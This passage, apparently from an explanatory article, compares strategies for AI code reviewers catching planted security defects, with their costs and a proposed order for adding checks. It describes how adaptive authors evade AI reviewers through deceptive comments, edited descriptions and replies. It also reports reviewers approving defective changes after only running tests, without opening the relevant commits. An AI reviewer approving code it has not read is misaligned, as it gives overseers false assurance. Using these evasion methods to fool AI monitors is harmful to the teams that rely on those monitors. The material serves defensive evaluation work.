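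The AI reviewers ran the project's existing tests more often when they missed the defect than when they caught it, and in most of those misses the tests passed. In one case, Sonnet 5 ran all 22 of a project's tests and about 800,000 rounds of automatically generated inputs, then approved a defective change without opening the commits that contained the defect. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) found that in ordinary development, too, AI-written changes could pass every test without containing the correct fix, particularly when the original commit had added no test for it.

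Reviewers also missed defects in code they had not read. In long series of commits, Sonnet 5 displayed none of the planted lines in 38% of its misses, and GPT-6-Sol displayed none in 36%. Every review that caught a defect displayed at least one of those lines.

*CyberDual* covers only memory errors in C and C++, for which execution is especially informative. A tool called a sanitizer stops the program when it misuses memory, so the reviewer doesn't have to decide whether the result is wrong. But a program that shows a record to the wrong user may run without any error, and a test can expose the defect only if its author knows who should see the record.

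### Changing the instructions

Telling a model what to distrust takes little effort. Under ordinary instructions, the five commercial models in Thornton's test missed a total of 14 defects in code with deceptive comments that they had caught when the comments were absent. The total was 4 when the instructions said to treat all comments as untrusted, and 10 when they required a fixed method of listing inputs and dangerous operations and tracing the paths between them. Thornton suggests that the fixed method made models less likely to notice race conditions and logic errors. Each combination was run only once, so the difference between 14 and 10 could easily be due to chance.

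Steinberg and Gal told five AI reviewers to act as penetration testers, who look for ways to exploit code. With this instruction, the reviewers approved 3.0% to 17.6% of vulnerable changes. Steinberg and Gal measured the false alarm rate for only one model, a small one, and it was 4.6%.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that elaborate prompts can also make a model more likely to criticize correct code and to justify wrong decisions with persuasive explanations. One safeguard is to require the reviewer to name the vulnerability behind each decision to block a change and to cite code from the repository as evidence, as *From Verdict to Diagnosis* does. That code may lie outside the proposed change, so the reviewer needs access to the rest of the project.

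### Comparing strategies on the same changes

Gong and colleagues compared strategies over five rounds, using Sonnet 5 for all of them except the one that replaced it with a stronger model, Fable 5.1. With static scanning, the reviewer had to resolve every confirmed warning before approving the change. With rechecking, it inspected the whole change again in each round. With root-cause checking, it checked whether a revision prevented the underlying security violation.

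| Strategy | Not approved in round 1 | Still caught after round 5 | Review cost for all 33 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 23 | 0 | $12 |
| Stronger model, same instructions | 26 | 18 | $96 |
| Static scanning | 22 | 20 | $50 |
| Rechecking the whole change | 28 | 22 | $53 |
| Root-cause checking | 26 | 23 | $52 |
| Running a supplied exploit | 30 | 29 | $73 |

Ordinary review scores zero because Gong and colleagues selected changes that it had eventually approved. The first-round results show more about how the strategies differ. Static scanning initially stopped one change fewer than ordinary review, but it let only two more through as the author revised the code, while the stronger model let through eight more. An evaluator who tested only first submissions would have ranked the stronger model above static scanning.

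The ranking of the four realistic strategies is uncertain. The largest gap is between the stronger model, which caught 18 changes, and root-cause checking, which caught 23. The stronger model also caught one change that no other strategy did, so McNemar's test would give a p-value of at least 0.125 for this gap. The stronger model was more clearly poor value here, since it cost almost twice as much as root-cause checking. Gong and colleagues did not test the stronger model with root-cause instructions, a combination that might have done better than either alone.

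The stricter strategies cost more partly because they require additional rounds. Ordinary review approved the changes after 77 reviews in total, at about $0.16 each. Root-cause checking kept rejecting most of them, so it needed up to 128 reviews, at about $0.41 each. Each review therefore cost about two and a half times as much as an ordinary one, and the total was more than four times as high.

None of the strategies rejected any of the 33 genuine fixes, so these figures include no false alarms, though everyday changes might cause some.

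Instructing the reviewer to check for the root cause failed in at least one case because the reviewer checked the wrong security property. In a more successful case, the reviewer timed the revised code on a demanding input and rejected the change because processing was still slow. The instruction helps only if the reviewer identifies the right root cause and keeps checking it as the code changes.

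A supplied exploit largely solves this problem because it shows the harmful behavior directly. The reviewer still missed four of the 33 changes. The reasons included an exploit that did not cover every path or kind of input, a substitute test that checked for a different flaw, and missing software needed to run the test. Real reviewers seldom have such an exploit, so catching 29 of 33 is closer to an ideal than to a realistic target.

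In this comparison, authors could change only the code. Against ordinary review, authors' success rate rose from 20.8% to 44.0% when they could also edit the pull request's description and reply to the reviewer. The stricter strategies might therefore catch fewer changes from an author who can do all three.

### An order for adding the checks

A team that already uses an AI reviewer could add these checks roughly in order of cost:

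1. Change the instructions. The reviewer should read every changed line, treat comments and descriptions as unverified claims, and not approve code merely because existing tests pass. This adds little beyond the cost of any extra reading and false alarms.
2. Supply static-analysis warnings. Thornton's version needed no extra model call, but someone has to maintain the tool and deal with its false warnings. Requiring the reviewer to scan the code and resolve the warnings cost about $1.50 per change in the experiment by Gong and colleagues, compared with $0.36 for ordinary review.
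3. Run saved exploits. After repairing a vulnerability, the team can keep its proof-of-concept exploit as a permanent test. This costs little computing time and catches the return of the same defect, but a revised version of the defect may need a different input.
4. Use root-cause checking on sensitive code, and require the reviewer to write and run new tests. Besides the higher model cost, this needs a build environment isolated from passwords, private data and the internet, because the reviewer will be running code that nobody has approved.
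5. Pay for a stronger model or a second reviewer if tests on the team's own code show that it catches enough of the remaining defects.

False alarms may cost more than the models. At the prices above, one root-cause review for each of 1,000 changes would cost about $250 more than ordinary review. Ten extra false alarms would cost the same if each takes $25 of a developer's time, as in the earlier example. Those ten would raise the false alarm rate by only about one percentage point, so the team should measure this rate after each step.

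Gong and colleagues also recommend withholding the location and explanation of security-sensitive issues, because an adaptive author can use them. Withholding them makes repairs harder for honest contributors. In an experiment they cite, coding agents fixed 21% of rejected changes when given explanations, compared with 8% without them. A compromise would be to send the details to a maintainer, who can decide whether to pass them on.

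Some defects are hard to find with any of these checks. A race condition may appear only when two operations run in a particular order, so a test can pass many times before it fails. Lekssays and colleagues excluded such defects because their graph cannot reliably represent behavior that depends on run-time events. Finding a timing flaw requires many careful measurements. Thornton reports that most commercial models missed a race condition, a timing flaw and a Java authorization flaw in uncommented code, and that all three persistently went undetected under other instructions and defenses.

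For authorization flaws, the team can write down which users may perform which actions and turn each rule into a test. For race conditions and timing flaws, it can use specialized tests where they exist and have someone with the relevant expertise review the code.
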